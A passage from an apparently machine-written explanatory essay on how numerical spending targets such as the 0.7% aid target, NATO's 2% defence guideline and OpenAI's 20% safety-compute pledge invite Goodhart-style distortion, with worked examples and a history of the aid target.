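# Numerical spending targets and how they distort what they fund

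## What a spending target is and how Goodhart's law applies to it

A spending target is a public commitment to spend a stated amount, or a stated share of a total, on a named purpose by a date. Governments set such targets for aid, defence and research. In October 1970, according to the research organisation Development Initiatives, the United Nations General Assembly called on every rich country to raise its foreign aid to at least 0.7% of its national product by the middle of the decade. AI companies can set targets for money or for compute, the computing capacity they use to train, study and run their models. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured so far to the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people.

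Spending targets are appealing because a percentage is easy to understand and harder to evade than a promise to do more. But the percentage measures money or machine time, while the people who asked for the target wanted the results the spending was supposed to produce. Officials and managers who must meet the target can often do so in ways that contribute little to those results. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law.

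### The parts of a target

A share target is a fraction whose numerator is the spending that counts toward a purpose and whose denominator is the total that spending is measured against. A complete target also has a deadline, someone who reports the figures and someone else who checks them.

| | 0.7% of income for aid | 20% of compute for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Official development assistance (ODA): government aid that meets an agreed definition | Compute for research on controlling superintelligent AI |
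| Denominator | Gross national income (GNI): the total income of a country's residents | The compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 |
| Deadline | The mid-1970s | Four years from July 2023 |
| Who reports | Donor governments | OpenAI named nobody |
| Who checks | The OECD | OpenAI named nobody |

The numerator depends on a definition that can change. For aid, the Development Assistance Committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sets the definition. According to the OECD's *Official development assistance*, the committee first defined official development assistance (ODA) in 1969, tightened the definition in 1972, and from the 2018 figures onward moved the headline number to "grant equivalents", which count roughly the gift element in a loan rather than the cash that changes hands. A government could therefore pay out the same sums and report a different amount of aid.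 The committee's members are donors, so the governments that face the target also decide what counts towards it.

The denominator can change too. GNI grows with the economy, so a government has to raise its aid every year to keep the same share, and a recession raises that share even if aid spending stays the same. OpenAI fixed its denominator at the compute it had secured by a particular date. If its total compute had then doubled twice, the promised amount would have been 5% of the new total.

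A spending target needs a clear schedule as well as a clear fraction. A promise of 20% over four years could mean 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or almost nothing until the last year. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited one unnamed source who said OpenAI never told the research team which schedule it meant.

Aid spending is reported and checked about as thoroughly as spending under any target could be. National statistical offices supply the income figures, according to the metadata page *Compare national and global data*, and the OECD collects, verifies and publishes the aid data, according to its brochure *Official Development Assistance*. This system can show whether a country reached 0.7% under the rules, which is what it was built to do, but whether the aid did any good is a separate question.

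Evaluators distinguish between inputs, outputs and outcomes. An input is the money or compute spent. An output is something the input produces, such as a clinic, a batch of vaccine doses or a new test for deception in an AI model. An outcome is the change in the world that people wanted, such as fewer children dying or a lower chance that an AI system escapes its operators' control. Spending targets measure inputs. This is reasonable in some ways, since whoever makes the promise controls the input and can count it within a year, while outcomes arrive late and have many causes. But an input is a useful indicator of an outcome only as long as it produces outputs that lead to that outcome.

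### Goodhart's law

The law comes from central banking. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they chose an intermediate target they could manage, the growth of the money supply. Each country picked the measure of the money supply that had tracked incomes and prices most steadily until then. By 1975 many of the relationships between these measures and incomes and prices had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash could explain part of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

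Goodhart summed this up at a conference in Sydney in 1975, saying that any statistical regularity economists observe "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". By his own account, the remark was a humorous throwaway line based on limited evidence and no deep analysis, so "law" is a somewhat strong word for it. Spending targets are still a close parallel, because a spending target is also an intermediate measure that someone can manage, used in place of a final outcome that nobody can manage directly.

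Goodhart's law can apply even when the original relationship was not a fluke. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) stresses that regularities can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Those institutions change when people are held accountable for different things.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell may have stated the idea before Goodhart, since he presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in May 1974. He argued that the more decisions depend on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second part of this claim matters most for spending, because it concerns damage to the work as well as to the statistics. In one of his examples, Soviet factory managers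 made the largest nails they could when their quota was in tonnes and the smallest when it was in items. Another example is the police "clearance rate", the share of crimes solved. Where superiors pressed for a high rate, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to extra burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal but said he took it seriously.

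The best-known wording came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less you can learn from it about any particular student. Strathern's version is the catchiest but also the least precise, because it leaves out why the measure fails and how badly.

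*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that explain why Goodhart's law holds. It describes them in general terms, using a "regulator" who uses a metric to pursue a goal. The spending examples below are invented to illustrate these mechanisms.

Regressional failure can occur even when nobody misbehaves. Any imperfect measure equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores favours large positive errors as well as real merit. Suppose a foundation ranks twenty AI companies by the share of their budgets that goes to safety and gives a prize to the top one. The winner probably does spend a large share of its budget on safety, but it probably also uses an unusually broad definition of safety spending, so its true share is likely to be lower than its reported one. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable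 with any inexact metric.

In the extremal variant, a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails outside it. A health ministry with a hundred trained nurses may use its first few million in aid very well. If donors multiply the sum by ten to reach a target, the ministry will run out of nurses long before it has spent the money, and the results of the earlier aid won't predict what the extra money will achieve.

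Causal failure occurs when an intervention changes a measure without changing what made it correlate with the goal. Suppose managers who worry about accidents both spend more on safety and prevent more accidents. Companies that spend more will then tend to have fewer accidents, but a rule that forces every company to spend more won't make managers worry more, so accidents may not fall.

The adversarial variant is the one most people have in mind when they complain about targets. It occurs when someone other than the target-setter knows the metric and acts on it to further their own aims. For example, a research director who hears that the company must show more safety spending might protect her projects by reclassifying several of them as safety projects. This is relabelling, which means counting existing or unrelated spending towards a target without changing what anyone does.

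The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Auditors can catch the research director, but they can do nothing about the missing nurses, because the ministry responsible may have reported its spending accurately.

### Why attention moves to the number

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) presents economists' standard model of what happens to the work that a target leaves out. In the model, an employee has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the unmeasured ones.

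A stripped-down version needs only a little algebra. Let *m* be the effort an official puts into the measured task, here getting money out of the door by December, and let *q* be the effort she puts into quality, here choosing good projects. She gains *r* for each unit of *m*, because her superiors watch the total, and *v* for each unit of *q*, out of professional pride. Her effort costs her ½*m*² + ½*q*² + *s·m·q*, where *s* lies between 0 and 1 and says how far work on one task makes the other more tiring. She raises *q* until one more unit costs as much as it gains, which gives:

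*q* = *v* − *s·m*

Each extra unit of effort on the number reduces her effort on quality by *s* units. With *v* = 10, *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 10, she puts about 6.7 units of effort into each task. If her employer raises *r* to 16, her effort on the number rises to about 14.7 and her effort on quality falls to about 2.7. She is working harder in total, and she may be entirely honest. Her effort has shifted because her employer made the number matter more.

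Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if the unmeasured task is important enough, the best reward for the measured one can be weak, or even zero. This is a reasonable argument against setting numerical targets at all, but it depends on the sign of *s*. If a bigger budget makes good work easier, say because it pays for the staff who vet projects, then *s* is negative and pushing for more spending also raises quality. Much of the disagreement about spending targets is over which case applies.

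### Useless or harmful

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses a simple mathematical case to show how bad the results can get when everyone keeps pushing on a measure. It writes the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is the error. It then takes a large pool of options, keeps only those with the highest *M*, and checks whether *M* still correlates with *G* among them. In the weak form of the law the correlation disappears and pushing the measure further is useless, while in the strong form the correlation turns negative and pushing further does harm.

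Which form appears depends on how often very large errors occur. If goal and error both follow a bell curve, the correlation falls towards zero, but so slowly that the measure stays usable for a long time. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, *M* keeps rising while the expected *G* levels off. If very large errors are more common than very large successes, the strong form can appear, because the options with the highest scores are then mostly errors. In such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that selecting anything narrower than the top 49% can be counterproductive even when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, which is very high for social science.

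For spending, the weak form is waste. Beyond some point extra money achieves nothing, and the loss is whatever else it could have funded. In the strong form, spending works against its own purpose. For instance, aid projects could tie up the few competent officials in a small country, or research that a company classes as safety work could mainly make its AI systems more capable (a capability externality).

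All of this assumes that the error and the goal are independent. With a fixed budget they are not, because money spent on padding cannot be spent on the real purpose. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, very large errors are possible and tend to occur with low values of the goal, and the expected value of the goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises. The paper also identifies a "benign" case, in which the measure loses its correlation with the goal but the goal keeps rising. So a finding that spending no longer predicts results does not by itself prove that the extra spending was wasted.

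I would not conclude more than that from these theorems. They describe choosing from a pool of options with known statistical properties, and Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that in real settings nobody can observe the goal or the error directly.

### Five ways to reach 25%

Suppose an AI developer has a budget of 100 for the year and spends 10 of it on real safety work. Its management has promised to spend 25% of the budget on safety. The developer could keep that promise in any of the following ways.

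| What the developer does | Reported share | What happens to safety work | What gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 15 of real money into good safety projects | 25 of 100 | Rises from 10 to 25 | Other work falls from 90 to 75 |
| Relabels 15 of existing work as safety | 25 of 100 | Stays at 10 | Nothing |
| Buys 15 of low-value safety work | 25 of 100 | Stays at 10, plus 15 of little use | Other work falls from 90 to 75 |
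| Books 15 of next year's safety spending early | 25 of 100 | Stays at 10 this year | Next year's figure |
| Shrinks the denominator to 40 | 10 of 40 | Stays at 10 | Nothing, if 60 merely drops out of the total |

The reported share is the same in every row, but only the first row is what the public thought it was getting. Even there, the gain depends on what the 15 was used for before.

Counting future spending early works best against a target that is checked only once. If the developer had planned to spend 25 on safety next year and counts 15 of it now, next year's report can show only 10, unless it also counts some of the following year's spending early. Over the two years, it does the same safety work it had already planned. A developer can also shrink the denominator simply by defining "the budget" as research spending, which leaves out the cost of serving customers. A safety compute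 share, the fraction of a developer's compute that it counts as safety work, therefore means very little until the developer says which compute the total includes.

An auditor might ask about additionality, the part of the reported spending that would not have happened without the target. This is a good test for relabelling, early booking and a shrunken denominator, which all have zero additionality. It does not catch low-value work, because the 15 spent on it is new money and fits the definition. To detect that problem, the auditor would have to look at outputs.

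Real organisations are also likely to combine methods. The developer could move 5 of real money into safety, relabel another 5 as safety and leave 20 out of the total. Reported safety spending would then be 20 out of 80, which is 25% again. No single step looks outrageous, but real safety spending would have risen by half, from 10 to 15, when the target implied that it would more than double.

Non-delivery is a different failure from any of these. If the developer raises its safety spending only to 12 and reports 12%, it has broken its promise, but the figure is true and nobody has distorted the work to fit it. OpenAI is accused of this kind of failure. Kahn's sources said that its safety team never received anything close to the promised compute. Goodhart's law hardly applies to such a case, because it describes what people do under pressure to hit a number, and a company that can ignore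 its number without consequences is under no such pressure.

The two failures call for opposite responses, so confusing them can do harm. Tougher enforcement is the natural response to non-delivery, but it also strengthens the incentive to relabel spending, book it early or use similar tactics. It can tempt the enforcers too. Goodhart observed that authorities who have set a target like to show success and may ignore manipulation they notice.

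## The case for setting a number

Most defenders of spending targets accept that targets can distort what they fund. *Should Theresa May Ditch the Aid Target?* (2017), a blog post from the think tank Center for Global Development, calls it crazy to judge aid by how much money is spent, but still backs the 0.7% target. *The Politics of 2 Percent* (Techau, 2015) reviews the faults of NATO's 2014 guideline that members spend 2% of GDP on defence within a decade, and concludes that it is "flawed but indispensable".

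Supporters of numerical spending targets argue that without a target, ministers will cut spending whose benefits come late, allies will wait for each other to spend, and outsiders will be unable to show who has fallen short.

### Binding the people who will want to cut

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it looks best in advance but not when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a minister counts anything that falls after the current year at 0.6 of its full value. An aid programme causes her 10 units of political pain in the year she funds it and brings benefits worth 14 in later years. When she looks ahead to a budget three years away, she discounts both the pain and the benefits and sees a gain of 0.6 × (14 − 10) = 2.4, so she plans to fund the programme. When that year arrives, the pain is immediate and she discounts only the benefits.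 She weighs 10 against 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 and cuts the programme. She sincerely intends to restore it the next year, but the same calculation will then lead her to cut it again.

A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes departing from the plan. In this example, any immediate penalty above 1.6 is enough to keep the minister to the plan. A later penalty has to exceed about 2.7, because she discounts future penalties too.

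The bill that became Britain's 2015 aid target Act required the Secretary of State to meet the 0.7% target every year and to lay a statement before Parliament in any year the government missed it. Michael Moore, the Liberal Democrat MP who sponsored the bill, explained these duties in the debate recorded in Hansard's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Bill* (2014). His colleague John Leech argued in the same debate that a law was needed because no one could guarantee that a future Parliament would support the spending. He said a government that wanted to drop it should have to do "an awful lot" to get away from it (Parallel Parliament, 2014).

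Leech's problem differs from the minister's. The minister would be grateful for the constraint, but a future government that values aid less would not, and its voters might ask why an earlier Parliament should decide their budget. Opponents of the bill raised a version of this objection when they asked why the law should protect aid and not the health service. James Gray, a Conservative who supported the 0.7% figure itself, asked the same question. Desmond Swayne, responding as the minister, said that the target was a long-standing international aspiration and that Britain wished to lead. The commitment argument provides a better answer. Patients vote in British elections and the recipients of British aid do not, so a government risks losing fewer votes by cutting aid than by making an equally harmful cut at home.

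The penalty in the Act is mild. Labour's Jim Murphy told the House that a future government would have to seek repeal if it wanted to renege, but the bill allowed for a missed year and required only an explanation. How much that hurts a government depends on how much MPs and voters care. According to a different post from the Center for Global Development, generous aid that is not politically stable without a law is unlikely to be stable with one. That is too strong as a general rule. A small penalty can stop a government that is only slightly tempted to cut, like the minister in the example, but not one that badly wants the money.

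Techau points out that NATO's ten-year deadline let the governments that signed in 2014 leave the hard budget choices to their successors, since hardly any of them could expect to be in power in 2024. Ministers can therefore take credit for promising to meet a distant target while making few of those choices themselves. The commitment argument is much stronger for a floor that applies every year than for a target with a distant deadline.

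Supporters add that a binding number helps recipients plan. Gordon Brown, the former prime minister, told the House that Britain could offer to match whatever extra money poor countries put into their own schools and clinics over a long period. Another MP gave the example of training and retaining doctors in countries such as Ethiopia. This is an advantage over a budget that ministers reopen every autumn, but a limited one, because the amount of aid still falls when the donor's economy shrinks.

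### Sharing a burden

Each NATO member benefits from what the others spend on defence. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) models this with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. A deterrent bought by one ally protects both, so the smaller country buys less than it would alone, and perhaps nothing. The alliance ends up with too little defence, and the larger country bears more than its share of the cost.

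As an invented example, suppose defence costs 6 per unit and *D* is the total amount the two countries have. One more unit is worth 12 − *D* to Little Atlantis and twice that to Big Atlantis. If each country were alone, Big would buy 9 units and Little would buy 6. When they share defence, Big still buys 9. Another unit is then worth only 3 to Little, so Little buys nothing. The total that maximises their joint benefit, net of cost, is 10.

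| | Total defence | Big's net benefit | Little's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does what suits it | 9 | 81 | 67.5 |
| Both pay in proportion to size | 10 | 100 | 50 |

A target set as a percentage of income is a way to move from the upper row to the lower one. It ends the argument about who owes what and raises the total. But Little is worse off by 17.5, so it has an incentive to sign the pledge and then not pay. Big could threaten to stop defending Little, but the threat would not be credible, because Big would rather buy 9 units by itself than go without. Techau describes much the same problem in Europe, where the United States wanted its allies to spend more but could not punish them severely because Europe was too important to abandon.

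The actual figures for 1964 fit the model loosely. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%, but Portugal, one of the smallest members, spent 7.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser also allow an exception in times of great danger. Britain, for example, did not reduce its effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces joined the war.

A spending target spreads the burden only if missing it has consequences. In defence, the consequence is mostly a loss of standing. Rynning (2015), in *NATO Must Put Its Money Where Its Mouth Is*, argues that an alliance whose members all spent 2% would have fewer critical shortfalls and more credibility. According to Techau, Americans had come to use the figure to sort partners from free riders, and Britain went to great lengths to stay above the line because falling below it would have meant losing prestige and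 bargaining power. Belgium had less to lose. It signed the 2014 declaration, and within months its defence minister announced that spending would fall to around 0.5% of GDP by 2019.

Aid campaigners make the bolder claim that one country can move the others by going first. Brown said that a British law could be a catalyst. An opponent replied that other donors were treating Britain's increases as an excuse to cut their own, which is what Olson and Zeckhauser's model predicts for a benefit that all donors share. Leading by example works only if other governments' embarrassment at the comparison outweighs their relief that another country is giving more. The 2017 post from the Center for Global Development credits British peer pressure with part of Germany's rise to 0.7%, but gives no evidence beyond the order of events.

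### Why a crude number can hold

Critics often call figures like 0.7% and 2% arbitrary, but the American economist Thomas Schelling offers a reason why that may not matter much. He told the Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, that his interest in bargaining came from five years in American foreign aid bureaus, where he worked largely on negotiations.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes most bargains as having a range of outcomes that both sides would accept rather than walk away. Each side could do better at any point in the range by holding out, and each knows that the other knows this. Talks end when they reach a point from which neither side expects the other to retreat. This focal point has to stand out from nearby outcomes because it is simple, has a precedent or has some other visible feature. Someone who has demanded 60% and falls back to 50% can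 hold firm there, but if he falls back to 49%, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding. The rationale for the focal point may be weak, but one good argument for it is that the two sides have no other obvious place to stop.

Schelling also noticed how often long talks over complicated formulas end in a crude rule. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* quotes a passage in which he gives the example of shares in proportion to gross national product. The aid and defence targets both take this form.

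A calculated target would be harder to defend. If economists worked out that rich countries ought to give 0.63% this year, every finance ministry would find an assumption to dispute, and next year's figure would be different. The number 0.7 isn't especially round, and its force now comes from precedent. *Donors unlikely to meet 0.7 percent aid target* (Valerio, 2014) traces it from the 1% that the World Council of Churches recommended in 1958, through the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen's proposal of 0.75%, to the Pearson Commission's 0.7%. Governments that aimed lower also chose numbers that stand out, with South Korea promising 0.25% and Australia 0.5%.

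The 2017 defence of the British target compares it to the 70 mph speed limit, which nobody wants to abolish just because 68 or 72 would do as well. This is a fair reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but the police enforce speed limits. Schelling's bargainers also have an incentive to agree, since both lose if they don't, whereas a donor that stops at 0.4% loses very little. A focal point can therefore explain why everyone argues about the same number, but not why anyone would spend that much. It can also stop movement in either direction, so a government that has climbed to 0.7% may stay there. Whether floors become ceilings in practice has to be checked against the spending data.

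### What outsiders can check

A numerical target lets campaigners use published figures to check quickly who has kept a promise. In 2014 Concord, a confederation of European aid charities, announced that only Britain, Sweden, Denmark and Luxembourg were meeting the European Union's 0.7% pledge (Devex, *The debate continues*, 2014). In *The aid question* (2012), Evans, who then ran the Overseas Development Institute, had doubts about the target but still thought Britain's aid budget gave it a way to hold other countries to account.

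In 2011 NATO had a working group develop measures of output, which are more informative than the 2% spending figure. The resulting report assessed 13 measures, including whether a country could deploy its forces and keep them in the field. NATO's planners use these measures every year, and Techau's sources said that they put real pressure on laggards inside the alliance. But the results are classified because no member wants to risk a public shaming over such detailed data, although members tolerate embarrassment over the 2% figure.

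Techau takes this as evidence that a simple number is politically powerful, and he is right that a secret index cannot inform a public debate. But governments may accept being judged publicly on their spending because it exposes less than being judged on what their armies can do.

The case for a spending target looks strongest where nobody can measure the result. When deterrence succeeds, for example, the result is a war that didn't happen. The same difficulty would be important to the case for having AI developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety, since nobody can count the disasters such research prevents. In these fields a government or company can always claim it is doing enough, but critics can at least hold it to a spending target.

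Invisible outcomes are a reason to set an input target, but they also make it riskier, because the target can be met for years without anyone noticing that the money has stopped doing any good. Invisible outcomes therefore justify a number only alongside some other check on quality, such as expert review of the work itself.

### Quantity and quality

Campaigners deny that they have to choose between more aid and better aid. Max Lawson of Oxfam told Valerio that this was a "false choice". When a House of Lords committee recommended in 2012 that Britain abandon the 0.7% pledge, he replied that breaking it would deprive millions of people of medicines, clean water and schooling (Civil Society, *Aid charities condemn House of Lords Committee report*, 2012). The ONE Campaign backed Moore's bill but insisted that how Britain spent the money should come first. It later produced scorecards that rated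 donors on both how much and how well they spent, according to Devex's *Donors need to pull their weight on development finance*.

In *Time to legislate on overseas aid*, Moore argued that a legal target would improve the quality of aid, because it would settle how much to spend and let the debate move on to how to spend it. Evans believed the target had too often done the opposite, drawing campaigners towards quantity and using up political capital they needed for showing what aid could do. Both accounts are plausible, and which is right may depend on whether the target is secure, because its supporters have to keep defending it while a government might still drop it.

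As introduced, Moore's bill would have set up an independent office to verify that Britain spent its aid well. Swayne thought the existing watchdogs were adequate. The summary in UK Parliament's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* (2015) mentions only that the Secretary of State must arrange independent evaluation. The law thus sets an exact amount for ministers to spend without defining what counts as spending it well.

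A numerical target is justified only if it raises real spending and the added spending is worth having, even if average quality falls. The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a donor spends £100 and each pound does 3 units of good, for a total of 300. A target raises spending to £140, and the extra £40 does only 1.5 units of good per pound. Average quality drops from 3 to about 2.6 units per pound, but the total rises to 360. If the extra £40 would have done 1 unit per pound elsewhere, the target produces a net gain of 20 units.

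That gain disappears if the rush to spend also damages the original programme. A fall of just under 7% in the value of the first 100 would wipe it out. Defenders think the margin is much larger. The 2017 post claims that the sum Britain willingly spends to save one life at home can save 100 or even 1,000 in poor countries, so even mediocre aid would beat most alternatives. But the claim has to hold for the next pound spent, and a high average doesn't show that it does. Brown's best evidence was about the next pound. He said donors had provided only half of the $200 million needed for a plan to put nearly 500,000 refugee children in Lebanon through school.

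A target can also change who has a claim on the budget. The other Center for Global Development post accepts that adopting a target does more good in the short run, even if the new spending is worse than the old. But it warns that the larger budget brings in new players with more political influence. If a later government cuts the budget, those players keep their share and the best programmes lose theirs. The donor could then end up doing less good than before it had a target.

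## The case against the 0.7% aid target

A crude number can be useful, but campaigners often treat 0.7% as more than that. Some present it as the amount of aid that poor countries need, others as a promise that rich countries made at the United Nations and then broke. The target's history gives little support to either claim. A separate objection is that guaranteeing a budget changes who gets to spend it, which would be true even if the target were perfectly calculated.

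### From 1% to 0.7%

The target began as 1% of national income, and the version the UN took up covered private investment as well as aid. Muniz and Ferreira (2022), in *Is the 0.7% goal of ODA/GNI still adequate for the recipients?*, trace the idea to the economist W. Arthur Lewis, who advised the leader of Britain's Labour Party in the 1950s. The World Council of Churches recommended the same figure in 1958. Clemens and Moss (2005), in *Ghost of 0.7%*, found no record of how the churches arrived at it. They guess that 1% was a round number that would double capital flows to poor countries, which were roughly 0.5% of rich countries' income in 1955.

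The reasoning in Washington was not much more rigorous. Walt Rostow, an economist on President Kennedy's staff, drafted part of a message on foreign aid in *Memorandum from Rostow to President Kennedy, March 13* (1961). He wrote that nobody could yet say precisely how much outside capital poor countries could use productively, but that "it may be useful to set a target", by which he meant growth of about 2% per person a year.

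In *That One Per Cent Aid Target: Some Reflections on the Arithmetic of International Targetry* (1969), Hans Singer, an economist who had worked for years in the UN's development system, traced the aid target to Kennedy's advisers and noted that it had a counterpart, a target of 5% growth for the recipients. In *Some Problems of International Aid* (1975), he asked whether the 1% should include private investment or short-term credit, and whether a dollar lent is worth as much as a dollar given.

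The 1% target that the donors' own committee adopted in 1964 counted private flows as well as official ones, so a country could meet it because its companies were investing abroad, whatever its government was doing. *The Evolving International Volume Targets* (Stokke, 2019) puts the two flows together at 2.19% of national product in Switzerland and 1.63% in Portugal in 1961. Donors as a group had exceeded 1% of their combined national income in the five years before the committee adopted the target, but by 1969 they had not done so again.

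Economists gave the 1% target a more respectable basis. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, in *International Aid for Underdeveloped Countries* (1961), argued that aid should bring poor countries to the point where they could keep growing without it. He and Hollis Chenery separately estimated how much foreign capital this would take, using versions of the savings-gap model.

Under the model's assumptions, output rises in fixed proportion to capital (machines, roads and buildings). Suppose it takes $4 of capital to produce $1 of output a year. A country with an output of $100 million then has $400 million of capital. To grow by 5%, it must add 5% to that capital, or $20 million. If its residents save only $15 million, foreigners have to supply the other $5 million.

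Rosenstein-Rodan put the total gap at $5.7 billion a year in the early 1960s. Chenery put it at $7.4 billion in 1962 and between $10 billion and $17 billion by 1970. Rich countries had a combined income of about $1 trillion, so a gap of roughly $10 billion was 1% of their income, which matched the churches' round number more or less by luck.

Lowering the target from 1% to 0.7% removed private money from it. Staff at UNCTAD, the UN's conference on trade and development, argued in 1968 that governments do not control private investment and that investors expect a return on it. Governments supplied two thirds to three quarters of all the capital, so the staff suggested a separate target of 0.75% for official aid, but the governments at the conference did not adopt it.

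The World Bank's president then asked Lester Pearson, a former Canadian prime minister, to lead a commission on the future of aid. Sartaj Aziz, who worked on its staff, told Clemens and Moss that 0.6% would have looked too modest, because official aid had already reached 0.54% in 1961 and France was giving 0.72%. He said the staff debated 0.70% and 0.75% and chose the lower figure as "simple, attainable and adequate". In 1969 the Pearson Commission recommended that donors reach 0.7% by 1975, or by 1980 at the latest.

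The commission's main audience was the United States Congress, which it failed to persuade. Fred Bergsten, who advised President Nixon on aid, avoided the target because he expected it to backfire with legislators. Henry Kissinger wrote of "our aversion to targetry". Clemens and Moss suspect that using the target to shame the United States still does more harm than good.

### Who promised what

A 1970 UN General Assembly resolution committed each rich country to "exert its best efforts" to reach 0.7% by the middle of the decade. Clemens and Moss found similar wording in later declarations, including the "concrete efforts" that heads of government promised in Monterrey in 2002. They conclude that no government ever agreed in a UN forum to actually reach 0.7%.

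Some governments also expressed doubts about the target. Stokke reports that in 1970 Canada and New Zealand objected to the deadline, Japan and Britain to the amount, and Italy to both, while France thought the amount too high.

Clemens and Moss slightly understate the commitment in the 1980 resolution. They quote it as promising a rapid increase in aid that would surpass 0.7% "where possible". The fuller text in Stokke adds that countries still below the target "should exert their best efforts" to reach it by 1985, or by the end of the decade at the latest. That is close to a commitment with a deadline. But "should" is weaker than "will", and France and Ireland stated at the time that they did not consider 0.7% an agreed international target.

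In 2005 Britain, France, Finland, Ireland, Belgium and Spain each pledged, outside the UN, to reach 0.7% by 2015. Critics can fairly accuse any of these governments that missed the target of breaking its word. They are wrong to accuse the United States of the same thing, because no American administration had accepted the target when Clemens and Moss were writing.

### The old calculation with new numbers

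Clemens and Moss also repeated the calculation that had once supported the target. Let *P* be the combined GDP of the poor countries, *R* that of the rich countries, *k* the capital needed for each dollar of output, *g* the desired growth rate and *s* the share of GDP that poor countries save. The capital they need from abroad, as a share of rich countries' GDP, is:

*P* × (*k* × *g* − *s*) / *R*

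They set *k* at 3.5, in the middle of the range that economists used in the 1960s, and *g* at 6%, the UN's growth target for the 1970s. With these values, poor countries have to invest 3.5 × 6% = 21% of their GDP. Subtracting their savings gives the gap. They then multiply the gap by the share of capital flows that is official aid, as UNCTAD's staff had done.

| Billions of current dollars | Poorest countries, 1963 | Poorest countries, 2003 | All developing countries, 1963 | All developing countries, 2003 |
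|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 98.5 | 1,103 | 407 | 7,125 |
| Investment needed (21% of GDP) | 20.7 | 231.6 | 85.5 | 1,496 |
| Domestic savings | 12.9 | 223.9 | 72.4 | 1,995 |
| Gap | 7.8 | 7.7 | 13.0 | −499 |
| Gap as share of rich countries' GDP | 0.64% | 0.03% | 1.07% | −1.76% |
| Aid as share of capital flows | 75% | 36% | 75% | 8% |
| Aid "needed" as share of rich countries' GDP | 0.48% | 0.01% | 0.80% | −0.14% |

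The gap for the poorest countries was almost the same in dollars in 1963 and 2003, but rich countries' GDP was 23 times as large in money terms by 2003. The poorest countries were also saving a much larger share of their GDP. Had they still been saving 13.1%, as in 1963, the gap in 2003 would have been about $87 billion, or 0.31% of rich countries' GDP.

The famous result of 0.01% should be compared with 0.48%, since both figures cover only the poorest countries. The original target was meant for all developing countries, for which the aid needed falls from 0.80% to below zero. Taken literally, a negative figure would mean that poor countries should send aid to rich ones.

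Muniz and Ferreira repeated the calculation for 2014 to 2018 and got a negative figure for developing countries in every year. The figure exceeded 0.7% only when they assumed both 7% growth and $4 of capital for each dollar of output.

All these figures pool savings across countries, so one country's surplus can hide another's shortfall. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of 100 and need to invest 21, but one saves 35 and the other saves 7. Together they save the 42 they need, so the method finds no gap, although the second country is 14 short and has no claim on the first country's savings. Muniz and Ferreira also calculated the need by region and found a positive need in sub-Saharan Africa in some years, though at most around 0.09% of rich countries' income. Pooling hides some of the need, but it cannot explain why the estimates are so far below 0.7%.

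Economists in the 1960s put *k* anywhere between 3 and 4. In the appendix to Clemens and Moss's paper, a *k* of 3 gives an aid need of 0.05% for all developing countries in 1963, and a *k* of 4 gives 1.55%. The results differ so much because the aid need is a small difference between two large numbers, and a modest change in either one changes it greatly. Even with the data of the time, the method could have justified any target in that range.

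The growth model behind the 0.7% target has also predicted badly. The economist William Easterly calculated that if aid had worked as the model assumes, income per person in Zambia would have reached about $20,000 by 1994, when it was actually about $600. Clemens and Moss used the model to calculate that giving 0.7% of rich countries' GDP to the poorest countries would make them grow by 11% a year. None of the 154 developing countries in their data, not even China, averaged that rate between 1980 and 2003.

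Clemens and Moss stress that they do not recommend 0.01%. They use this absurd result to discredit the method that produced it, and they succeed. But by Schelling's argument, a number can serve as a focal point even if the method behind it is unsound. A government can therefore use 0.7% as a convenient place to stop haggling, whatever its origins, but a campaigner who tells the public that 0.7% is what poor countries need is relying on the discredited method.

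### Starting from the recipient

Clemens and Moss think the 0.7% target is backwards because it bases aid on the size of a donor's economy, such as France's. To decide how much aid Ghana should get, they would ask what Ghana lacks, which of those things outsiders could usefully pay for, and how the money would affect Ghanaian institutions.

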